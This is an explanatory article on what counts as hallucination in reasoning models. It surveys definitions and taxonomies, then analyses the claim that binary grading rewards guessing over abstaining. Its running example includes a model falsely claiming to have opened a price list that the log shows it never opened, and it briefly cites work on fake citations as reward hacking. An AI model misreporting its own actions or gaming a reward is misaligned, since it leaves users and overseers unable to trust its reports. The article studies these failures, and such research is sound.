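# What Counts as Hallucination in Reasoning Models

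## What hallucination means in reasoning models

Hallucination is the usual name for language model text that reads well but is false, made up or unsupported. Researchers use the word for several different failures, and a model that writes out its reasoning before answering can produce four of them in a single reply.

In an invented example, a teacher tells a reasoning model that 17 pupils are going up the Eiffel Tower at 24 euros a ticket. She asks what the tickets will cost in total, whether the attached price list confirms the price, what year the tower opened, and how long the coach ride will take. She forgets to say where the coach leaves from. In its working, the model splits 17 × 24 into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, writes 340 + 58, and gets 398. It then replies that the tickets will cost 398 euros, adds "I opened the price list and the price is correct", and says that the tower opened in 1887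 and the coach ride will take 50 minutes.

The tower opened in 1889, so the date given is a *factual recall error*, a confident false statement about the world where a true answer exists. Seventeen times four is 68, so the working contains a *fabricated reasoning step*, one that is false, invalid or made up. The session log has no entry for opening a file, so the remark about the price list is an *invented action*. The 50 minutes is a confident answer to an *unanswerable problem*, since nobody can time a journey without knowing where it begins.

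### Models, reasoning and rewards

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Anything the model can reproduce about the Eiffel Tower without looking it up comes from those parameters. In post-training, developers make the model useful, partly with examples of good replies and partly with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

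A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. The model generates this text token by token, like the rest of its output, so the steps in it have no special guarantee of being correct. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) represents the process as a question, followed by a series of steps o₁, o₂, …, oₘ and a final answer A.

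An outcome reward depends only on A and ignores the steps. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or an answer key supplies the reward, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. The simplest outcome reward is 1 if A is correct and 0 otherwise. The teacher's 398 would receive 0. If the model had made a second slip that happened to cancel the first and had arrived at 408, it would have received 1, and training would have made both slips more likely along with the rest of the response.

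Many reasoning models can also use tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request to open a file or run code, and separate software carries it out and returns the result as text. That software can keep a log that doesn't depend on what the model later writes about what it did.

An abstention is a response that declines to give a definite answer, states uncertainty, or identifies missing information. The question "Where does the coach leave from?" would have been an abstention. Binary scoring gives an abstention the same 0 as a wrong answer, which is the basis for the claim that grading rewards guessing. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that nobody could fulfil and found that two reasoning models sometimes used up their whole output budget on reasoning and never produced an answer. These failures to answer are not abstentions, because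 they don't tell the user that the request was impossible.

### From unsupported text to confident error

"Hallucination" had a favourable sense when it entered computing. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace it to computer vision, where it meant filling in detail that an image lacked, as when a program sharpens a blurry picture. Image captioning researchers later used it for the error of mentioning an object that is not in the picture, and researchers working on text adopted a similar sense.

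Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defined the textual sense precisely. They studied programs that summarize a BBC news article in one sentence, and they counted a summary as hallucinated if the article didn't support every part of it. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the article. Given a story about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", though the article mentions Khan only as a likely rival. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that isn't in the article, such as the first name "Nigel" for Goldsmith.

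Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether a statement is true. The article never gives the year of the election, so a summary that includes "2016" contains an extrinsic hallucination, even though 2016 is the right year. The journalist's own summary contains the same hallucination. Maynez and colleagues call such cases factual hallucinations and argue that they are acceptable when they improve the summary.

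Extrinsic hallucinations that were true were also uncommon. Annotators checked the output of four systems and the human-written summaries against 500 articles. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations, most of them extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. In practice, "unsupported by the article" and "false" described nearly the same sentences, which is probably one reason the meaning of "hallucination" could shift so easily from the first to the second.

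The survey by Ji and colleagues still defines hallucination relative to the source, as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one cannot be confirmed or refuted from it. One odd result of this definition is that a model hallucinates when it repeats a real person's phone number from its training data, because the number is not in the text the user supplied.

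The meaning of "source" changes with the task. The source is the article in summarization, the table of data when a program turns figures into prose, and the earlier conversation in dialogue. When a user asks a question without supplying a document, the answer has no text to be faithful to. Ji and colleagues report that researchers on question answering mostly treat world knowledge as the source, so an answer is unfaithful if it is false.

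Later taxonomies include both meanings. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) describes a scheme by Huang and colleagues that separates factual hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, from fidelity hallucinations, which conflict with the user's instructions or the context. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into eleven types. One is the factual recall error, in which the model gets a single fact wrong because it cannot accurately recall or access the information it needs. The paper's example is a model that lists TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words, as one of three pretrained language models.

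Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their formal analysis divides plausible strings of text into valid ones and errors, and it counts statements such as "I don't know this person's birthday" as valid. The paper keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changes their meanings. An intrinsic hallucination now contradicts the user's prompt, as when the model miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or external reality. Under these definitions, the "2016" in the election summary would no longer count as an error.

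Whether hallucination is inevitable can depend on whether abstention counts as a failure. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes a well-known theorem that any language model a computer can run will inevitably hallucinate. The theorem defines hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the single correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors if that answer isn't scored as an error. The two results don't contradict each other because they use different definitions of hallucination.

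Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, go further than Kalai and colleagues by defining a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. Under this definition, a wrong answer phrased as "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1887" would not be a hallucination. They reject plausibility as the criterion because current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output looks plausible and the criterion would exclude almost nothing. They also argue that confident errors are more dangerous because they give the reader no cue to check.

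Under this definition, a response is confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. The rule is easy to apply, though some responses don't fit it neatly. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the three models with the lowest hallucination rates hedged 29% of their hallucinations, meaning that the response admitted something was wrong with the request but wrote the impossible code anyway. The study counts these responses as hallucinations, but a strict reading of Kim and colleagues' rule could exclude at least some of them.

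All of the earlier senses are still in use. Cossio lists ethical violations and failures to follow instructions as types of hallucination, alongside invented facts, which is so broad that the word means little more than "bad output".

### Rival words

Some researchers would prefer to replace "hallucination" with "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill a gap in memory. Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a perception without an external stimulus, and a language model answering a trivia question perceives nothing. *Confabulation* (2024) reports the case for the alternative term. It does not suggest sensory experience or consciousness, its supporters consider it more neutral towards people with mental health disorders, and it signals that the falsehood is not malicious.

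*AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of the proposed replacements, is more doubtful about "confabulation" because that word is also associated with mental illness. It favors "fact fabrication" more, since the term covers many of the same cases without the negative associations. Kim and colleagues report that about 40% of the researchers in a 2024 survey by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also preferred "fabrication". But in ordinary English, people who fabricate something usually do so on purpose, and supporters of "confabulation" wanted a word that conveys a lack of purpose.

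A new word would not settle the definition, because "confabulation" already has conflicting technical senses. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* describes one sense, in which it means arbitrary answers that change across repeated samples of the same prompt. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that no rewording of the question corrects. The three wrong birthdays fit both definitions, but a popular misconception that a model repeats every time fits only Kim and colleagues' definition.

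### What researchers count

Kim and colleagues collected the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences (ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP) between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by how they defined the term.

| Definition of hallucination | Share of the 91 papers |
|---|---|
| Confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Any factual error, however the model words it | 40% |
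| Output unfaithful to a given document or context | 21% |
| Output that is logically inconsistent within one response | 4% |

Only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty. Researchers seem to know that this is a problem. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors before showing them any hypothesis, and 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but four said their own work had done so.

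Only 24 people responded, and the search by title misses studies of the same failures under other names, such as "factuality" or "unfaithful reasoning". The 35% is also generous, since Kim and colleagues note that papers which define hallucination as confident error do not always measure it that way. Still, a few unusual respondents could not explain a gap of 23 to 4. When asked which dimensions matter most for sorting hallucinations, with several choices allowed, 19 of the 24 picked whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has, and very few picked the type of task.

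Kim and colleagues sort papers by how they define hallucination, which is a different division from the four failures in the teacher's exchange. They place TreeCut, Jialin Ouyang's set of unanswerable maths problems, under confident error; ToolBeHonest, a benchmark for models that use tools, under any factual error; and a 2025 audit of reasoning models by Haolang Lu and colleagues under inconsistent output. So papers can differ both in what they require of an error, such as confidence, and in which kind of statement they examine, and the word "hallucination" covers all the combinations. A reader who knows only what a study requires of an error can't tell which failure it observed.

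### Four things to check against

It is more practical to sort the failures by what a checker would have to look at. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that nobody should call something a hallucination without first naming the reference it contradicts. For reasoning models, four references cover most of the failures described in the literature.

| Failure | Check the statement against | What the checker needs |
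|---|---|---|
| Factual recall error | The world | A reliable source or answer key |
| Fabricated reasoning step | The validity of the step | The premises, and the rules of arithmetic or logic |
| Invented action | The record of what the model did | The log of tool calls, files and results |
| Confident answer to an unanswerable problem | Whether the question has an answer | The question itself, with its gap or false premise |

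*Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of AI agents that work together on industrial tasks, classifies errors in a way that matches the first three rows of the table fairly well. It calls an error factual if ground-truth data contradict it, which a checker can establish from a single step. An error is referential if the agent mentions an observation or result that appears nowhere in the earlier steps, so a checker needs the history to find it. A logical error is a conclusion that does not follow from its premises, even when the premises are correct.

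*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, uses five categories: unsupported premises, invalid inferences, reuse of earlier errors, inconsistency between the visible reasoning and the answer, and failures of action. The four-way division has no separate categories for reuse and inconsistency, which both concern how statements relate to each other. Neither scheme has a separate category for unanswerable questions, perhaps because the fault begins with the question rather than with a particular step.

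The factual category is broader than the type it is named after. Xu and colleagues separate recall errors from muddled inferences about facts and from invented entities, but their own detection model often confused recall errors with muddled inferences, and often labeled both as no hallucination. An encyclopedia is enough to show that a date is wrong, but deciding which of the two kinds of error it is requires a guess about what went wrong inside the model.

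It helps to label each statement separately instead of the whole reply, because a single statement can fail more than one check. A false fact inside the chain of thought is both a factual recall error and a fabricated reasoning step. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) looks for such facts by giving a checking model a trivia question along with another model's reasoning and answer, and asking for three false facts that were central to how that model reached or justified its answer. Because the prompt asks for three, the checking model will tend to list three, so this method can collect examples but cannot by itself establish how common they are. Impossible coding requests produce another overlap. In 43% of the hallucinations in *Refusing the Impossible*, the code used only real components and ran without trouble, but a comment, a function name or the explanation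 described it as doing something it could not do. In these cases, the request had no correct solution and the description of the code was also false.

A response can also pass one check and fail another. The listed price may really be 24 euros, in which case the model was right about the price but still falsely claimed to have opened the file. A chain of thought can contain an invalid step and still end in the right number. A grader has to check whether a question is answerable before checking the reply, because an unanswerable question has no true answer to compare the reply with. A grader who supplies one anyway has misread the problem.

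Some cases are still hard to classify. When a model miscounts the letters in a word and writes only the number, there is no visible step to inspect. This mistake could also be called a false statement about the world, but it fits better with the reasoning errors because a checker would count the letters rather than look anything up.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader objection to classifications of this kind. Each category describes how a text relates to a reference and leaves out the reader, so an error that a user notices and discounts gets the same label as one that the user acts on. The objection is fair, and it is a good reason not to treat a hallucination rate as a measure of harm, but it does not help determine whether the model opened the file.

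The four checks leave out the model's intentions too. If a colleague falsely said "I opened the price list", it would probably be a lie, which requires that the speaker believe otherwise and mean to mislead. A log can show that the sentence is false without showing what the model believed or intended. Hicks and colleagues, as summarized by Müller and colleagues, argue that language models are indifferent to truth, in which case the concept of lying hardly applies to them. Others may disagree, but to prove their case they would need to show more than that a model had the correct information. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* describes models that know the relevant facts and still produce a false statement partway through their reasoning, influenced by the surrounding text.

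Readers' impressions cannot settle the matter either. In a study by Müller and colleagues, 193 people set out to provoke hallucinations in chatbots and rated the replies on a scale from −1 to +1. They gave factual accuracy 0.34 and the absence of deceptive presentation only 0.09. These ratings reflect how the replies came across to the participants, which may have little to do with anything the model was aiming at.

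## What the grading-incentive account claims

The *grading-incentive account*, the best-known explanation of hallucination, holds that hallucinations persist because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. It doesn't depend on what a model believes or intends. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models, like students, guess because a blank earns no marks. A student who is unsure of a date might get the mark by writing "September 30" but won't get it by writing "Sometime in autumn".

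One half of the paper argues on statistical grounds that a pretrained model fitted closely to even error-free text will still produce some errors. The other half covers post-training, where developers could remove those errors but have only partly managed to. Only this half involves grading. It consists of a short proof, a survey of benchmarks, and an assumption about how developers respond to benchmarks. Santosh Vempala, presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues in December 2025, called it "entirely theoretical". An undated Georgia Tech notice, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, announces an article of the same name in *Nature* by the same four researchers. The new title mentions only evaluation, whereas the 2025 abstract also attributed hallucinations to training.

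### A proof that abstaining never pays

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it scores every plausible response to a question either 0 or 1, uses both scores, and gives every abstention 0. The test-taker knows this but doesn't know which responses score 1. The paper represents the test-taker's beliefs about which ones do as a probability distribution over binary graders. According to Observation 1, an abstention never has the highest expected score, whatever those beliefs are.

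The proof compares expected scores. An abstention has an expected score of 0 because every binary grader gives it 0. Every binary grader gives 1 to some other response, and there are finitely many plausible responses, so at least one of them has some chance of scoring 1 and therefore an expected score above 0.

Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has an expected score of about 0.003, which is more than 0. The paper also compares two hypothetical models that differ only in how they respond when uncertain. Model A signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses and scores higher on a binary test.

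Observation 1 gives the direction of the incentive but not its strength. A test-taker who is 60% sure of an answer loses an expected 0.6 points by abstaining, over 200 times what the birthday guesser loses.

The grading-incentive account also does not specify how the model should word its answer. If a grader accepts "I'm not certain, but I think 1889", that response earns the same 1 as a flat "1889", so the grading rewards guessing but not sounding confident. This matters if a hallucination is a confident error, as Kim and colleagues define it. Binary metrics give hedged answers no credit only when the grader treats them as abstentions, though the paper describes binary metrics as giving no credit to answers that express uncertainty.

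### Nine benchmarks out of ten

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. Eight came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of fields.

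Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR are multiple-choice tests, and BBH mixes multiple choice with exact matching. MATH, Omni-MATH and the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that aren't multiple choice compare the model's answer with a known solution. IFEval checks whether a response follows instructions such as "do not use any commas", and combines several pass-or-fail scores into one. SWE-bench runs tests on the model's code, so a broken fix and "I couldn't find the bug" both get 0.

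WildBench is the exception. It uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a scale from 1 to 10. But its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a fair response containing hallucinations.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them in mid-2025 for their prominence. The wider HELM collection has hundreds of evaluations, including BBQ, a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is the correct answer to many questions. Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reply that extra measures have little influence while the main scoreboards rank models by accuracy. They point out that OpenAI and Google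 publish results on many of the same tests. This is decent evidence that developers care about these scores, but it doesn't show which rewards any company used in training.

### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The instructions would give a *confidence target* t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

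Suppose a model is 30% confident in an answer, meaning that the answer has a 30% chance of being right. Under binary grading, answering has an expected score of 0.3, so the model should answer. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 0.5/0.5 = 1 point, and the expected score is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, so the model should abstain.

An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t). This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Setting t = 0 removes the penalty and gives binary grading.

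| Chance of being right | Binary (t = 0) | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The September 2025 text gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula yields 0.75/0.25 = 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would score better on average than abstaining at any confidence above two thirds. The same section describes the ideal behavior as saying "I don't know" when the chance of being right is greater than the target, which is backwards.

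Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, and so have hallucination researchers. Kalai and colleagues suggest two changes to this practice. The first is to state the confidence threshold in the prompt. If the penalty is unstated, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another. Stating the threshold lets a single model do best at any threshold by answering only when its confidence is higher. They call this behavioral calibration, and an examiner can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a probability. The second change is to add the penalties to benchmarks that developers already use, such as SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test would be easy to ignore.

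In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below show their figures rescored.

| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, binary | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, t = 0.5 | −4 | −51 |

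The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher under binary grading, despite making nearly three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would put it behind. At t = 0.5 both models score below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat them. These figures show that the choice of scoring rule changes the ranking, but not how much of the gap in errors comes from grading, because nobody told the models about a penalty and they differ in more than how their developers graded them.

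The problem with the binary grading that Kalai and colleagues criticize is that it gives abstentions the same low score as errors, not that it has only two scores. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training with a two-valued reward that penalizes any incorrect content, and reports that this reduced hallucination more than the other methods it compared. A bare "I don't know" contains nothing incorrect, so it would presumably escape the penalty.

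### How a scoring rule could change a model

In the OpenAI summary, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but argue that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. RLVR can encourage guessing more directly, because the grader's score can be the training reward.

One common training method has the model write several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one of eight responses is correct, four are wrong and three are abstentions. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for everything else, the average is 1/8. The correct response is 7/8 above it and the other seven are 1/8 below it, so training discourages the abstentions as much as the wrong answers. If wrong answers get −1 instead, the average falls to −3/8, and the abstentions, still at 0, are above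 it. *TruthRL* (2025) describes this difference and reports that a binary reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero.

This mechanism is weak on questions where a guess is almost certain to be wrong. If all eight responses score 0, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. With random guesses at a birthday, this would happen in about 98% of groups. So the training pressure to guess probably comes mostly from questions the model has a reasonable chance of getting right, even though Observation 1 also applies to questions where a guess is almost certain to fail.

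*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess because of rewards. It argues that a model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, since it only computes the next token, and that incentives affect the style of its output but cannot remove the need to generate something. The paper describes the mechanism correctly, but reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to choose in any richer sense. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and a reward can make it more or less likely. The 52% abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini shows that a model that always generates text can still decline to answer.

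Confidence targets may work better as test scores than as training rewards. At t = 0.5, the rule gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with these fixed rewards can make a model abstain so much early on that all the responses in a group get the same reward and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such failures and presents it as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. These failures do not affect the proof of Observation 1, which concerns the best-scoring response and not whether training will find it.

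### Three things grading might explain

The grading-incentive account could explain why errors arise at all, why they survive post-training, or why training a model to reason sometimes increases them. Evidence on one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the origin of errors to the statistics of pretraining, to models that represent a task poorly, and to false statements in the training text, not to grading. Their analysis of grading starts with a base model that already makes errors, though their statement in the abstract that models hallucinate "because the training and evaluation procedures reward guessing" is easy to read as a claim about origins.

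Kalai and colleagues mainly claim that grading helps errors persist. They accept that post-training has reduced some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but argue that further progress is difficult while the main benchmarks reward guessing. In the OpenAI summary, they say that hallucinations persist "partly" for this reason, which allows for other causes. In a talk on this work, Vempala was more optimistic. He saw no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucination to zero, since a model can always answer "I don't know."

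The paper says very little about increases in hallucination. It mentions that current post-training "may even" make some hallucinations worse, and it reproduces a chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 70%. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But worse calibration doesn't necessarily mean more errors, and Vempala described post-training as reducing both hallucination and calibration.

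"Why Language Models Hallucinate" doesn't claim that training a model to reason increases hallucination. In its one worked example of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" and correctly counted one D, whereas DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, repeatedly miscounted. Kalai and colleagues warn that reasoning and web search are not complete solutions, because binary grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing. Someone could extend the account by arguing that RLVR applies binary grading more intensively than earlier training did and so produces more guessing. This hypothesis is reasonable but needs separate evidence.

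### When Observation 1 applies

Kalai and colleagues don't list the conditions under which Observation 1 bears directly on a particular hallucination. The three below are inferred from their definitions and proof.

- The grader scores the false statement itself.
- A guess can earn credit.
- The model can abstain, but abstaining earns nothing.

The question "What year did the Eiffel Tower open?" meets all three conditions if the teacher marks it against an answer key. The model can guess, one of its guesses might be the correct year, 1889, and "I don't know" scores 0.

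The ticket calculation is different because an outcome reward gives a solution with two canceling mistakes the same score of 1 as a flawless one. Observation 1 gives no reason to prefer the mistakes. The observation would become relevant if the teacher also marked each line of working and gave no credit for "I'm not sure how to do this step".

A grader that checks only the total neither rewards nor penalizes the claim "I opened the price list." A grader that reads the claim but can't see the log might reward the false claim for its apparent thoroughness. But the paper's framework doesn't fit this case well, because it excludes errors that nobody can judge from the prompt and response alone, such as an answer about cellphones when the user privately meant landlines. A false claim about a file seems to be one of these errors, unless the log counts as part of the prompt.

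The paper's definition of a binary grader requires some response other than an abstention to score 1. In the coach example, no definite journey time deserves a 1 because the starting point is missing. A grader that gives 0 to every reply therefore isn't binary in the paper's sense, and neither is one that gives 1 to "Where does the coach leave from?", so Observation 1 doesn't apply to either grader. It could apply if the answer key wrongly listed "50 minutes" or a lenient judge accepted that answer. This is a realistic possibility, since Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct.

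A test format can also leave no way to abstain. If every permitted response is one of four options, Observation 1 is vacuously true, because there is no abstention to compare with a guess.

Whether an error meets these conditions depends as much on the grader as on the error. The same false step can meet them when a teacher reads the working but not when a training run checks only the final number. So grading can sometimes affect reasoning steps and claims about actions.

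Defenders of the account can also reply that a model uses the same parameters for everything it writes, so a habit of guessing learned on trivia could show up on unanswerable problems or in reports about its own actions, where guessing earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues come close to this argument when they say that models are always in "test-taking" mode.

The reply is plausible, but it goes beyond what Observation 1 proves. It is a claim about how training generalizes, and it could be true of unanswerable problems but false of invented actions. It also has to be testable, since otherwise a defender could attribute any error to habits from an earlier test. One testable prediction is that if developers change the grading only on ordinary factual questions, errors should also fall where the three conditions don't hold.

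### Measuring the share explained

An error can persist because the model can't retrieve the fact, because its training discouraged abstaining, or both. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. To separate them, it compares obscure but real items with unanswerable ones, on the reasoning that the model has about equally little information about both but the honest answer is different.

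The most direct way to measure the contribution of grading is to change the grading and nothing else. The *share explained* is the resulting fall in errors, as a fraction of the errors under the original grading. If e₀ is the error rate for one kind of failure under binary grading, and e₁ is the rate after the change, then

share explained = (e₀ − e₁) / e₀.

If a model gives wrong answers to 40 of 100 questions after binary training and to 10 after otherwise identical training with a penalty for errors, binary grading explains 30 of the 40 errors, or 75%. If the model also falsely claims to have opened a file in 20 of 100 tasks under both schemes, binary grading explains none of those claims. Combining the two failures would show a fall from 60 errors to 30, or 50%, which is not the correct share for either failure.

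The models being compared may differ only in grading. They must have the same starting model, training questions and amount of training, and they must be tested on the same questions with the same instructions. This rules out most comparisons between commercial models, including the two in the SimpleQA table.

The share explained should also be reported with the model's accuracy, because a model that abstains on everything would make no errors and score 100%, but would be useless. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining and finds that this controls a trade-off between accuracy and fewer wrong answers. A model's share therefore depends on the penalty used and the loss of correct answers accepted.

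Even if a penalty for wrong answers would have prevented a large share of errors, that wouldn't show that binary grading created them. A penalty can teach a model to withhold false statements it picked up in pretraining, before any grading. Preventing errors this way is close to what Kalai and colleagues mean when they say that grading lets hallucinations persist. Testing whether grading increased errors requires comparing the same model before and after binary training.

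## Errors of factual recall

Models tend to get a fact wrong when few people ever wrote it down, such as a private person's birthday or the month in which a regional minister heard about a new border crossing. A current model would seldom miss the year the Eiffel Tower opened, because guidebooks and encyclopedias repeat 1889 so often. When a model gets an obscure fact wrong, it lacks a reliable answer and gives a definite one anyway. Pretraining largely explains why it lacks a reliable answer, and grading mostly affects whether it answers regardless.

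### Why a base model gets facts wrong

Kalai and colleagues use pet photos to illustrate the problem. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from enough labeled pictures. If the labels were the pets' birthdays instead, no program could learn to predict them, because a birthday has nothing to do with how an animal looks. A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, has the same difficulty with arbitrary facts. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but nothing in a person's name indicates when they were born.

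Their proof turns the language model into a judge of statements. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. An examiner prepares a quiz in which half the items come from error-free training text and the other half are random picks from E. The judge accepts a statement if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If the judge gets a share m of the quiz wrong, then Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when it writes text obeys

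error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones. The term δ is a weak measure of calibration that compares the share of training text above the 1/|E| threshold with the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

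The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model makes errors when it writes. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model must write that statement with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. The statement's chance of being a given quiz item is only 1/(2|E|), which explains the factor of 2. If the judge rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. When δ is small, the model still puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. Valid statements are too few to hold much of this probability, so most of it goes to errors.

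Suppose the model has never seen a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge therefore gets half the quiz wrong, so m is 1/2, and δ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate of a random guess is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

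### Facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues use this result to relate errors to the *singleton rate*, which a developer could in principle measure. It is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once in the training data. They consider facts with no pattern, where each question has one randomly chosen correct answer and "I don't know" is also valid. A base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

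Facts seen only once matter, even though a model can memorize them, because they indicate how many facts the model never saw. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text contains 100 statements about birthdays: 50 about Einstein, 30 about Marie Curie, and one each about 20 other people. If the text had continued, roughly 20% of the next statements would probably have been about someone new. The model can only guess those people's birthdays, and a base model does guess, because it imitates text in which people usually state the date.

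The full theorem subtracts correction terms that are large unless there is a lot of training data. With N training examples, the largest correction is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. For a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and at least about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the bound much in general.

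The bound is a minimum, and models can do considerably worse. Kalai and colleagues discuss invented references in their *Nature* article of April 2026. Academics list their publications on web pages, CVs and preprint servers, so few titles appear only once and the bound is low. Models have still been notorious for making up references. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. So a base model can make errors even on facts that its training text repeats many times.

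They also show that adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't remove the problem, since the bound already allows for many such examples. But the bound applies only to calibrated models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors of this kind but would be badly calibrated. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior.

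### Guessing more and abstaining less

Post-training can change what a model does when it lacks a reliable answer, even if it teaches the model no new facts. Binary grading favors guessing, since some guess always has a higher expected score than an abstention. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports results that look much like the effect of a preference for guessing. OpenAI tested three reasoning models on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people.

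| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

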